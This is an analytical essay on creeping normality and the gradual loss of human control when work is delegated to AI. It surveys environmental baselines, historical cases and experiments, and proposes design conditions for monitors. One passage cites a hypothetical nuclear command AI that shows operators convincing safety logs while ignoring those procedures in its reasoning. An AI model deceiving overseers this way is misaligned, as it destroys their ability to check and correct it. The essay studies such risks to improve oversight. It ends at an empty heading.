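Even an honest AI adviser could fail to reveal a gradual loss of control if nobody asks about it. An official worried about blame may spend ten years asking which procedure applies or how to avoid complaints, and get correct answers every time, without ever asking whether the department still controls its own decisions. Developers could design the adviser to raise the subject unprompted, but users may dislike it if it does so often.

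In a comment on Davidson's notes, Kulveit questions whether leaders would have any real power. A government's AI might serve the government as an institution, while the minister nominally in charge merely approved its decisions. Kulveit compares this to Britain, where the state still does many things in the king's name. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power through a subtle process. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Britain is therefore a better example of rulers seeing a loss of power they could not stop than of rulers failing to notice one.

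### What a monitor needs in order to work

A record, a monitor or an adviser can reveal a gradual loss only if five conditions hold. The first is that somebody sets the reference before the loss begins. If the insurance office starts keeping records two years after a decline of 1 point a month began, its reference is 76, and it will never detect the first 24 points. WMO can measure warming since 1850–1900 only because people recorded temperatures at the time. An AI system can log everything from its first day of work, but that may be too late, because the most useful comparison is often with the period when people did the work themselves.

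The measuring instrument also has to stay the same, which is difficult with AI because companies keep updating their models. Suppose the office uses an AI model to identify important claims and then calculates what share of them staff have read. The old version marks 100 claims as important, and staff have read 60 of them, so the share is 60%. An updated version marks only 75 as important, and staff have read 54 of those, so the share rises to 72% even though staff haven't read any more claims. The office could avoid this by running both versions on the same claims for a few months and correcting for the difference, or by keeping the old version only for measurement.

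To notice gradual loss, a monitor needs a fixed reference for what is normal. Many programs that detect unusual activity keep training on recent data, so their reference moves. Their operators have good reason for this, since a program that still used the conditions of five years ago as its reference would send alerts constantly. But as the slower decline in the table shows, a program with a moving reference may never detect a steady loss. AI advisers may have the same weakness, since an adviser retrained every year on recent writing could pick up the norms of people who have already adapted. WMO's solution of keeping both references would also work here, with one program using the moving reference to detect sudden faults and another comparing the present with the original figures.

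Whoever controls the monitor should be independent of the people it could embarrass. A manager who earns a bonus for cutting review costs has a reason to reset the monitor's reference or raise its limit. Fujimoto and Benz observe that current AI commitments focus on developers verifying themselves, and argue that military systems need checks by several parties. They also imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators convincing logs of every safety procedure while ignoring those procedures in its actual reasoning. If such a system kept the only record, nobody could discover the deception by reading that record.

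Relying on a single monitor also leaves people without an independent check. Fujimoto and Benz describe an AI system that scans hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak. People could come to depend on that system alone, though reliable monitoring may require many kinds of experts. Asking AI to watch for gradual losses is itself a form of delegation, so it carries the same risks.

The last condition is that the recipient can act on the alert. Alerting junior staff with no authority achieves little, while alerting the board is more useful if the board wants to hear it. Forethought makes the related point that a tool won't be adopted just because it benefits an organisation as a whole, since an individual inside it has to risk their reputation and resources to introduce it.

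An office with an 80% chance of meeting each of the five conditions would meet all five only about a third of the time if the chances were statistically independent. They are probably linked, since an independent controller would also have reason to protect the reference and the measuring instrument. The controller's independence is therefore a sensible condition to secure first.

### Whether the change is bad

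A fixed record can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this problem with many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would welcome the change. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that a large body of research since Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison has found that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever people make fewer decisions would therefore flag many improvements. Davidson goes further and argues that not handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

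The best reply is that a record still lets people judge the whole change instead of the separate steps. They may decide that they are happy with it, which is better than accepting it by default. To decide well, they will need other evidence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests adding social science research, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. For example, staff at two offices might have gone from reading every file to reading 40%. In one office, staff explain that they leave routine claims to the system and still overrule it on difficult ones. In the other, they admit that they no longer know how to decide a claim. The records of how many files staff read would be identical, but the interviews would show that only the second office has a serious problem.

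### Competition among people who can all see the loss

Better information may also be useless if competition forces people to delegate anyway. Fujimoto and Benz describe how this could happen in an arms race. Military leaders compare human-controlled systems with AI systems that are faster and possibly cheaper, and conclude that refusing to adopt AI would be irresponsible. They may all know exactly how much control people are giving up. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, since decades of measurements against fixed references have not stopped greenhouse gas concentrations from rising.

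However, competitors who want to stop need a way to check that their rivals have stopped too, and shared records could provide one. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries might each insist that their adversaries keep people in control of military systems. Nuclear arms control offers an example of such a check. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, so experts developed equipment to tell them apart by their neutron emissions.

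It would be much harder to check who or what makes a decision. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements, and that countries have failed for decades to agree on formal verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. Davidson adds that one country's AI might have to inspect all of a rival AI's code and training data to verify that it would keep a promise. The rival country would probably refuse, for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets.

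## Surveys, historical cases and the charge that creeping normality cannot be tested

The arguments on both sides assume that people sometimes accept a large change because it comes in small steps. Sceptics reply that this explanation cannot be tested because it fits any outcome. Its defenders can say that the change came too fast if people protest, and that people had grown used to it if they do not.

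The philosopher Karl Popper made the same complaint about Alfred Adler's psychology. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's followers could explain both by feelings of inferiority, because the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper concluded that a theory no behaviour could contradict was not scientific. Creeping normality has this fault whenever someone invokes it after the event without having first said how slow a change must be or how to tell that people have adapted.

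Sceptics seem to make this charge mostly in passing, and no published critique has become the standard statement of it. They also object that people use the idea of creeping normality too freely.

### Other explanations for silence

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system read a growing share of its scans until radiologists read only a fifth of them, and no radiologist complains. An outsider could not tell why from their silence alone. The radiologists may have adapted to each step, or they may have studied the error rates and given informed consent to the change. They may object but be afraid to say so. The hospital may keep the overall figures secret, so that each radiologist knows only about their own scans. Or they may earn a bonus that depends on how many scans the department gets through.

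As with the insurance staff, the remedy depends on which of these is true. If the radiologists had looked at the evidence and agreed, there would be nothing to remedy, and telling them they had merely got used to the loss would be condescending.

Accounts that attribute accidents to normalization of deviance or "drift into failure" face a related objection about hindsight. "Drift into failure" is the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's term for an organisation's slow movement towards disaster through decisions that seemed reasonable at the time. Investigators usually look for such a pattern after an accident, when they already know which decisions mattered. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had been told how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told did.

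Investigators also study the organisations that failed and rarely the ones that didn't. Suppose 90 out of 100 chemical plants relax a safety rule over ten years, and three plants then have serious accidents for reasons unrelated to those rules. Investigators would still have a 73% chance of finding relaxed rules at all three. To show that gradual relaxation is dangerous, they would have to compare plants that relaxed their rules with plants that didn't.

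Vaughan's study of Challenger partly avoids the problem of hindsight because NASA's archives show what people considered acceptable before the launch, whatever they said later. The archives can't show how often organisations accept similar risks without an accident.

### Easter Island

Diamond's account of Easter Island (Rapa Nui) is the best-known illustration of creeping normality, but later research disputes much of the history. Diamond cited estimates of 7,000 to 20,000 inhabitants and wrote that the population began to crash around 1700, falling to between a quarter and a tenth of its former size. He linked the crash to deforestation, which left the islanders without timber for the canoes they needed to hunt porpoises and exposed their fields to erosion.

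A crash on that scale should have left traces in the islanders' DNA, because a population that shrinks severely loses genetic variety. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, looked for these traces in the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Most of the 15 probably lived after Europeans arrived in 1722 but before the disasters of the 1860s. The researchers simulated many possible population histories and compared them with the real genomes. The best match was a small population that grew steadily after settlement. Histories in which the population fell by half or more in the 1600s did not fit.

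This is strong evidence against the crash Diamond described, although the method is less able to rule out a milder decline. It also measures "effective" population size, a genetic quantity that is hard to convert into a number of inhabitants. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues stress that their data cover only population and cannot measure the ecological damage.

Archaeologists had reached a similar conclusion from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more material to date. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, used 201 dates from 47 archaeological deposits to compare four models of population growth. One had no environmental influence, and the others added the loss of palms, a drier climate or both. All four showed steady growth until Europeans arrived. The sample was too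 small to show which model was best, so the loss of palms may have affected the population, but no model produced a collapse.

Lima and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to argue for collapses in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700, but DiNapoli and colleagues reply that the apparent peak around 1500 is probably an artefact of how Lima's team converted radiocarbon measurements into calendar dates. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who co-wrote this reply, are long-standing critics of the collapse story. In *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) “Ecocide”* (Hunt and Lipo, 2009), they argued that the population collapsed only after European contact, through disease and slave trading. Hunt also appears in the University of Arizona's *Study challenges popular idea that Easter Islanders committed 'ecocide'*, which reports that the island's rock gardens covered only enough land to feed a few thousand people. The DNA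 study is therefore especially valuable, because it comes from a separate team and uses a different kind of evidence.

The population's best-documented collapse was sudden and violent. Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders in the 1860s, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110. Creeping normality is not needed to explain why the islanders failed to prevent this.

Still, creeping normality doesn't require a population collapse. The islanders could have lost their forest without noticing and survived, and nobody disputes that they lost it. Whether this was creeping normality depends on how slowly the forest disappeared, whether people noticed, and whether they would have objected to losing it all at once.

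The pace of deforestation is uncertain because researchers have changed the date of settlement. DiNapoli and colleagues put it in the twelfth or thirteenth century. On that dating, nobody was there to cut trees in 800, when Diamond thought the clearing was well under way. If people arrived in 1200 and the palms died out soon after 1400, which is when Diamond believed they did, the loss took about two centuries instead of six. If some forest survived until shortly before 1722, the loss could have taken five. People are much more likely to notice a change within one lifetime if it takes two centuries than if it takes five or six.

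Rats also make it harder to say what the islanders could have noticed. Diamond already blamed them in part for the loss of the palms, because every preserved palm nut from the island's caves had been gnawed. Hunt and Lipo give rats a larger role in *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), arguing that rats and human clearing together destroyed the forest. In their model, the rat population could reach 11.2 million within 47 years, and rats that ate 95% of the seeds could stop the palms from regenerating. Critics such as Mieth and Bork consider the rats' part negligible.

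If Hunt and Lipo are right, the early loss may have been even harder to see than Diamond supposed. Related palms can live for up to 500 years and take about 70 years to bear fruit, according to Binghamton University. An islander could have walked through a forest of tall, healthy palms that had almost no young trees to replace them. But people would then have missed the loss more because its cause was hidden than because they adapted to small steps.

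There is no direct evidence of what the islanders noticed. Diamond prefaced his explanation with "I suspect". He also supposed that powerful islanders would have overridden any objector, and if so, this was a case of powerlessness. Oral tradition is one possible source of evidence. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments on the DNA study, the geneticist Phillip Wilcox criticised the researchers for not asking the Rapanui themselves for oral histories of a collapse. Such histories might also record how people regarded the forest.

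It is also unclear whether the islanders would have objected. DiNapoli and colleagues find no evidence that palms were an important food, and they argue that clearing made room for stone-mulched gardens that produced more. Islanders who wanted gardens might have cleared the whole forest in a year if they could. But they lost the timber for large canoes, which they may have regretted. Easter Island can illustrate how creeping normality might work, but it provides almost no evidence that creeping normality happened there.

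### The boiling frog

Nineteenth-century physiologists heated frogs slowly to see how they would react, and their results conflicted. In 1869, Friedrich Goltz found that frogs whose brains he had removed stayed in the water as it warmed, while intact frogs tried to escape when it reached about 25°C. In 1872, Heinzmann reported that intact frogs would stay until they died if he heated them slowly enough. William Sedgwick later attributed the disagreement to the rate of heating, which was almost 4°C a minute in Goltz's experiment and less than 0.2°C a minute in Heinzmann's.

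Edward Scripture's textbook *The New Psychology* (1897) described a frog in water that warmed by 0.002°C a second. The frog died after two and a half hours without having moved. Scripture presented this as proof that a live frog could be boiled, but at that rate the water would have warmed by only 18°C, so the frog would have died of heat well below boiling point.

In 2002, the zoologist Victor Hutchison called the legend entirely incorrect. He explained that when researchers warm the water by about 2°F a minute, a frog becomes more and more active and eventually tries to escape. This shows that frogs react to heating most people would call slow, but it doesn't directly refute Heinzmann's older result, because he heated the water at about a sixth of that rate.

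Frogs' reactions to heat are poor evidence about how people react to social change, but the frog story is a useful example of how to answer the charge that creeping normality cannot be tested. The claim that frogs stay in water that is heated slowly enough is unfalsifiable, because anyone can say that a frog which jumped out was heated too fast. Specifying a rate, such as 0.2°C a minute, makes the claim testable, because even one frog jumping out at that rate would count against it.

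### Checking perceptions against a record

Conservation scientists faced the same problem with shifting baseline syndrome and proposed a way to test it. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Papworth and colleagues (2009) set two conditions for identifying the syndrome, whether as generational or personal amnesia. The environment must have changed, and researchers must be able to check people's perceptions of the change against biological data.

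Suppose records show that a typical day's catch in a fishing village fell from 100 kg to 40 kg over thirty years. Researchers ask everyone what a typical catch was thirty years ago. If the older fishers say 100 kg and the younger ones say 50 kg, the village shows generational amnesia. If even those who were fishing at the time say 40 kg, they show personal amnesia. If everyone says about 100 kg, there is neither kind of amnesia.

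Without the records, researchers could treat almost any answers as support for the idea. They could interpret a difference between old and young as generational amnesia and agreement between them as personal amnesia. They also could not recognise a memory illusion, in which older people remember a decline that never happened. The records make the idea testable because they could show that people of all ages remember the past correctly, which would count against it.

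Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*. They asked 330 people about long-term changes in ten British bird species and compared the answers with survey data. Older people's answers agreed with the data significantly better than younger people's. Nostalgia does not easily explain this, because people who imagined a richer past would have no reason to match the data more closely.

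Jones and colleagues also found that older people were more likely to see a need for conservation action, though only for three declining species. This links people's knowledge of a loss to whether they accept it, but it doesn't establish that ignorance caused the acceptance, because older people may care more about birds for other reasons. The survey couldn't show whether people would have reacted more strongly if the birds had vanished in a single year.

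### What 73 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from Soga and Gaston's review of 73 studies, which contained 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived environmental change. The studies covered 30 countries, and about 80% of the measures came from people whose work depends on the environment, such as farmers and fishers. Soga and Gaston sorted the measures by whether older or younger people held the higher baseline, that is, remembered or expected a better environment.

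| Type of change | Older people higher | Younger people higher | Unclear or conflicting | Older people's share of clear results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24 | 7 | 11 | 77.4% |
| Depletion of resources, mostly fish | 22 | 1 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Environmental degradation | 6 | 1 | 0 | 85.7% |
| Loss of biodiversity | 3 | 0 | 2 | too few to test |
| All | 55 | 9 | 13 | 85.9% |

If age made no difference, a split as uneven as 55 to 9 among the 64 clear results would be extremely unlikely. But the headline figure of 85.9% leaves out the 13 unclear results. Older people held the higher baseline in 71% of all 77 measures, and in only 57% of those on climate change.

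Soga and Gaston counted the studies' results, a method called vote counting, because the studies were too different for a standard meta-analysis. Their review therefore could not estimate how large the age difference is, and a tiny, statistically insignificant difference in a small survey counted as much as a large difference in a big one. Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while some other studies found almost no difference between ages.

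The studies were also of modest quality, scoring an average of 2.0 out of 5. Only half accounted for even one other factor, such as gender, that might explain the age difference. Publication bias may have inflated the total, especially in fisheries research, where the idea began and where researchers may not have published studies that found no effect. Another 46 results in the opposite direction would be needed to make the split even, which seems like a lot to have gone unpublished. Unpublished studies with no clear result wouldn't affect the split, but they would make the pattern look less universal.

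Soga and Gaston acknowledge that older people may have remembered declines that never happened, and most of the studies lacked the historical data to check. They doubt this had much effect, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. That is a reasonable defence of the overall direction of the results, but it doesn't rule out older people exaggerating the size of a real decline.

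Surveys are also hard to interpret because people of different ages have lived through different amounts of change. Some studies asked people what they considered normal, and others asked how much they thought conditions had changed. If a fish stock falls by 1 point a year, someone who has fished for forty years will report a fall of 40 points and someone who has fished for five will report a fall of 5, and both will be right about their own experience. To find out whether the younger fisher underestimates the total loss, researchers need to ask both about the same year.

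All the studies also questioned people of different ages at a single point in time. Soga and Gaston point out that this cannot show whether the population's baseline is falling, and they call for studies that follow people over many years. The review therefore provides good evidence that older and younger people often see environmental change differently. It provides much less evidence that gradual change makes people accept losses, because Soga and Gaston excluded studies that measured only people's support for environmental action.

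### Loose evidence and failed predictions

Some research applies much weaker standards than Papworth and colleagues proposed. Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, reviewed 84 studies of what people of different ages know about useful plants. They counted a study as evidence of the syndrome if younger people knew less and the study mentioned that plants or other natural resources were declining. They found that 54% of the studies met this standard.

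The mentions of decline were usually anecdotal. In one study from Uganda, people reported that some native plants had disappeared or become scarce. Knowing fewer plants is also different from having a lower baseline, because a 20-year-old who knows few medicinal plants may still know that the forest used to be larger. As Hanazaki and colleagues point out, a 20-year-old may know fewer plants than a 70-year-old only because learning about them takes time. To separate lost knowledge from knowledge that people have yet to gain, researchers would have to compare today's 20-year-olds with 20-year-olds of fifty years ago.

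A recent study from Brazil shows that a prediction about shifting baselines can fail. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) compared two communities in the state of Pernambuco. One is next to a forest damaged by fires, logging and the spread of sugarcane, and the other is next to a forest guarded by a sugarcane company. The researchers asked residents whether ten kinds of medicinal tree had become more or less common since their childhood or since they first used them. They predicted that older people would report larger changes, especially beside the damaged forest.

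This didn't happen. Perceptions of how common the trees were did not differ significantly between age groups in either community. Some older groups knew more species than some younger ones, but this gap didn't clearly depend on the condition of the forest.

da Silva and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that older residents pass on what they know and that many of the trees also grow in small orchards. They also suggest that the environment may have changed too gradually for age groups to develop different perceptions. A sceptic could hardly ask for a better example of the problem. The researchers expected a gradual loss to produce differences between old and young, and when none appeared, gradualness became a possible reason for their absence.

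The researchers offer this only as a possibility and describe their study as exploratory. They had satellite data on forest loss but no historical counts of the ten trees, so they cannot tell whether people of all ages were equally right or equally wrong. With only two communities, they also cannot separate the effect of the forest from other differences between the places. The study is useful mainly because they stated a prediction that could fail and then reported that it had.

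### When standards become stricter

People's standards can also become stricter over time. The psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) introduced the term "concept creep" for the way psychologists have widened ideas such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. Bullying, for example, once referred mainly to repeated, deliberate aggression by schoolchildren against a less powerful peer. Researchers later applied the term to adults at work and to behaviour online, and some relaxed the requirement that the aggression be repeated or deliberate. Haslam attributes these changes mainly to growing sensitivity to harm.

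Concept creep is a problem for anyone who thinks that people's standards always decline. It also gives sceptics another way to argue that creeping normality cannot be tested, because one of the two ideas fits any change in what people tolerate. Creeping normality covers the cases where they tolerate more, and concept creep covers those where they tolerate less.

A moving reference offers a partial answer because it predicts when each should occur. People should accept more harm when it rises steadily, and object to levels they once considered ordinary when it falls steadily. If standards become stricter while conditions stay the same or deteriorate, a moving reference cannot be the main explanation. Haslam's account, which emphasises growing moral concern, allows for that pattern.

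Staff in an office that delegates work to AI could become stricter about some things and more lax about others. If the system makes fewer errors each year, they may start to treat a minor mistake in a letter as a serious failure. They may also come to accept that nobody reads most of the files. A survey that asks only whether they are satisfied with standards would not distinguish these two changes. Changing standards can also distort comparisons between surveys from different years. If the share of staff who report "serious errors" stays at 20% for ten years, the system may be no better, or it may have improved while staff became stricter. Researchers can tell which happened by asking staff to rate the same set of old cases every year.

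### A test for AI cases

The following five-part test for creeping normality in delegation to AI is this reference's own proposal. The first two conditions come from Papworth and colleagues, and the three new ones concern acceptance. The examples use the insurance office whose staff once read every claim decision and, after five years, read 40% of them.

| Condition | Evidence from the office | What would count against creeping normality |
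|---|---|---|
| Someone has measured the loss | Records of the share of decisions that staff read each month | The share has not fallen |
| Someone has measured perceptions | Staff state what share they think people read five years ago, and what share they consider normal | Staff know the original share and still consider it normal |
| References differ with exposure | Staff who worked under the old arrangement, or have recently seen its figures, consider a higher share normal | Exposure to the old arrangement makes no difference |
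| People resist the same change more if it comes at once | Similar staff reject a single cut to 40% more often than a series of small cuts | They accept both equally often |
| Rival explanations have been checked | Anonymous surveys, error rates, pay schemes and a record of what managers disclosed | Consent, fear, secrecy or self-interest explains the silence equally well |

Researchers should write down their predictions before they collect the answers, including how slow a change must be to count as gradual. If the loss is 1 percentage point a month, the model with a reference set on arrival predicts that people who joined at the start will regard about 100% as normal, and people who joined in month 30 about 70%. If both groups say 100%, the newcomers have learned about the past and show no generational amnesia.

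The fourth condition separates creeping normality from shifting baseline syndrome, and it is the hardest to test fairly because people who go through a change in steps have time to learn as well as adapt. Staff who approve twelve cuts of 5 points over three years will have seen three years of results before the last one. If the system has worked well, they have good reason to worry less than people who face the whole cut on the first day. Researchers could control for this by showing both groups the same three years of error figures. If the people facing the single cut then accept it just as readily, the others had probably learned from experience. If they still resist it much more, the small steps themselves probably made a difference.

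The survey of British birds comes closest to meeting the first three conditions, but it doesn't address the fourth, which requires controlled experiments comparing gradual and abrupt change. The Easter Island case meets only the first condition.

A case that fails for lack of early records remains undecided, and many AI cases will probably fail this way. Sceptics can justifiably reject creeping normality as the explanation, but they cannot conclude that nothing was lost.

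## Controlled experiments on gradual change and on delegation

Researchers can show that small steps make people accept a loss only by putting two similar groups through the same loss, one gradually and the other all at once. Gino and Bazerman (2009) did this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* with people who checked someone else's work. Their four studies are the closest laboratory match to supervising an AI system that slowly gets worse. Gino and Bazerman reported a large effect, but a later replication failed and Bazerman no longer stands by the paper.

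### Checking an estimator who drifts

In the first study, 76 participants looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve estimates of how much money it held. The jar always held about $10. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in round 11. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round from round 2 and also reached $14 in round 11. From round 11 to round 16, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the group that had seen the sudden jump approved 24%.

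The pay scheme gave participants a reason to overlook inaccurate estimates. Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10%. Approving a $14 estimate that was this inaccurate therefore earned 56 cents, against an average fine of 50 cents. Gino and Bazerman wanted to imitate the position of auditors, who have a financial reason to please the companies they check. In later studies, they changed the incentives to see whether money explained the result.

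| Study | Participants | How approvers earned money | Approved, gradual group | Approved, abrupt group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | As in study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

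Approvals dropped when participants had less to gain from them, but the gradual group approved more in every version. In study 4, participants lost a dollar for approving an inflated estimate, so those approvals were presumably honest mistakes.

Study 2 helps to distinguish failing to notice inflated estimates from accepting them. After twelve rounds as approvers, participants estimated the contents of the jar themselves for four rounds and earned money only if they came within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. Gradual exposure seems to have raised the amount people perceived in the jar, but only by about a dollar. Yet 59% of the gradual group had approved an estimate of $14 in round 12. That is 26% above $11.14, and approvers had to sign that an estimate was within 10% of the truth. The average could hide a few people who believed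 the $14 estimate, but many of the others probably suspected that it was too high and signed anyway.

In study 1, the gradual group's approvals rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12 although the estimate stayed the same, which is hard to explain by gradual adaptation. Gino and Bazerman suggest that people may become less sensitive to repeated violations. That could explain a similar jump in the abrupt group, from 3% to 24%, because those participants saw their first violation in round 11. It seems to fit the gradual group less well, because they had been seeing estimates more than 10% too high since round 4.

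The failed replication matters more than these details. On Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Gino report what they know about the data, Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. He said that it did not confirm the original results and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data himself. FORRT's list of replication attempts for research in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* records one failure for this paper and no successes, though the failure may be the one Bazerman describes.

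Harvard has separately investigated allegations against Gino, in the *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, 2023). The existence of that investigation does not settle whether the penny-jar finding holds. The failed replication counts against the finding regardless of any questions about Gino's other work.

The 52% and 24% should not be cited as evidence about supervising AI, because the result failed to replicate. That failure doesn't prove that people catch gradual misconduct as readily as sudden misconduct. The design is still worth keeping, though it left out much of what happens in an institution. Participants worked alone for a single session and had no old reports to look up. They also saw the jar in every round, an advantage that most overseers lack. An official who approves an AI system's summaries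 often doesn't see the material being summarized.

### Drifting into one's own misconduct

Managers who delegate a little more each month are changing their own conduct as well as watching someone else's. Several experiments have tested whether people become dishonest in small steps, and their results conflict.

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues argue in *The slippery slope* that a series of gradually increasing indiscretions makes people behave less ethically through moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why the usual rules don't apply to what they are doing. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments on how people who cheat repeatedly switch to cheating all the time. Gradual change, unfair financial deprivation and rewards that served the cheater made the switch more likely. Making people more aware of their self-interested actions made it less likely.

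In *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs describes four experiments on corruption that provide evidence against the idea that small violations prepare people for large ones. Participants were more willing to act corruptly when the opportunity came abruptly than when it came gradually. One possible reason is that people who jump straight to a large violation have to justify only one act rather than a series.

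If this applied to delegation, a company might find it easier to hand over a whole department in one decision than to remove its reviewers one by one, which would be the reverse of creeping normality. But the comparison is loose, because participants in these experiments knew they were tempted to do something wrong. A manager who lets an AI system settle another category of routine claims may not see it as a temptation.

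### When standards tighten

Standards can also become stricter as conditions improve. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people widened a category as its clear examples became rare. When blue dots became rare, people started to count purple ones as blue. When threatening faces became rare, they started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they started to object to harmless ones.

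Creeping normality requires the opposite movement, with people narrowing what they consider unacceptable as it becomes more common. A moving reference point could produce both movements. Suppose a reviewer scores the severity of an AI system's errors from 0 to 100 and treats an error as serious if it is more than 10 points above the recent average. While the average is 40, the limit is 50. If the system improves and the average drops to 20, the limit drops to 30, so an error of 35 that used to pass now counts as serious. If the system deteriorates and the average rises to 60, the limit rises to 70, so an error of 65 that used to count as serious now passes. Levari and colleagues' results support the case where the limit drops, but they don't establish the case where it rises, which is the one that matters for gradual losses.

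Some widening of ideas seems to come from the way people compare each item with those they have seen recently. Haslam attributed the widening of ideas such as bullying mainly to growing sensitivity to harm, but that would not explain the results with dots, because people have no moral feelings about the colour of a dot.

The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues warned participants about it, and even when they instructed participants to resist it and paid them to do so. If the same is true when standards loosen, a training course on creeping normality may not prevent it, and staff would do better to compare new work with a fixed set of old cases.

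Other tasks produce the opposite result. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to many studies, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. Searchers become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas the participants who judged dots became more willing.

People who oversee AI do both kinds of work. Looking for one dangerous command in a long log of an agent's actions resembles visual search, so overseers might miss more dangerous commands as they become rarer. Grading the tone of each letter an AI writes is more like judging dots, so reviewers might object to ever smaller faults. A single office could then complain more about trivial errors while catching fewer serious ones, and its managers would learn very little about either kind of error from the number of complaints.

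### The form of an alert

People may be unmoved by a long record of gradual change even when they see it. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested two ways of presenting the same gradual trend. They told 799 people about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where residents skated. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen completely each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

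On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graphs rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, and people who saw the temperature graphs rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought temperatures had changed more, even though only the other group had seen the temperatures. The difference in impact ratings is moderate. Given the variation within each group, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

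The researchers suspected that yes/no data make gradual change look sudden. In a second experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw a lake graph thought it showed a point of marked change, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. None of the graphs had such a point, because the underlying trend was steady. People who thought they saw one gave higher impact ratings.

Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that reproduces the same mistake. The model searches for the year that best divides a series into two parts with different averages. With temperatures, it can treat a run of warm winters as ordinary variation around an unchanged average. It can do this less easily with a yes/no series, so when the lake stops freezing in most years, the model tends to infer that the chance of freezing changed in a particular year. It was therefore more likely to find sharp breaks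 in the lake data than in the temperature data, even though the chance of freezing had changed gradually.

A replication with 440 people produced the same difference in perceived impact. A third group of 301 people saw either lake graphs or temperature graphs with a trend line. The lake graphs still had more effect, so people had not simply overlooked the rise in temperature. An experiment with 247 people that used real records of temperatures and lake ice gave a similar result. The work later appeared in Nature Human Behaviour as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

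Emotion, rather than format, may explain the result. People associate a frozen lake with skating, while 2 degrees on a thermometer may mean nothing in particular to them. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a summary of the research for general readers, acknowledges that emotional connection could contribute. A fairer test of the format alone would use temperature for both groups, but tell one group only whether each winter was above or below freezing.

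The experiments suggest that a yes/no history from an AI monitor would get more attention than a falling average. An alert could read "staff reviewed fewer than 80% of decisions in nine of the last twelve months" instead of giving the average fall per month. But someone has to choose the limit, and different limits make the same decline look like a crisis that began on different dates. In the insurance office, where the share of decisions that staff review falls from 100% by 1 point a month, it first drops below 95% in month 6, below 80% in month 21 and below 50% in month 51.

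A false date could lead managers to blame the wrong cause. If the office updated its AI system in month 20, they might blame the update for a decline that began long before. They also couldn't tell a share of 79% from one of 40%, because both produce the same "no". A good alert would therefore pair the yes/no history with the original figure and the current one. The history would attract attention, and the two figures would show how large the loss was and how long it had taken.

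These participants rated a fictional town or somebody else's lake, and none of them had lived through the change or had to pay for a remedy. They saw up to eighty years of data in one picture, but in an office that is getting used to a loss, usually nobody is looking at such a picture. The experiments are better evidence about how to present a record than about how people adapt without one.

### How long adaptation takes

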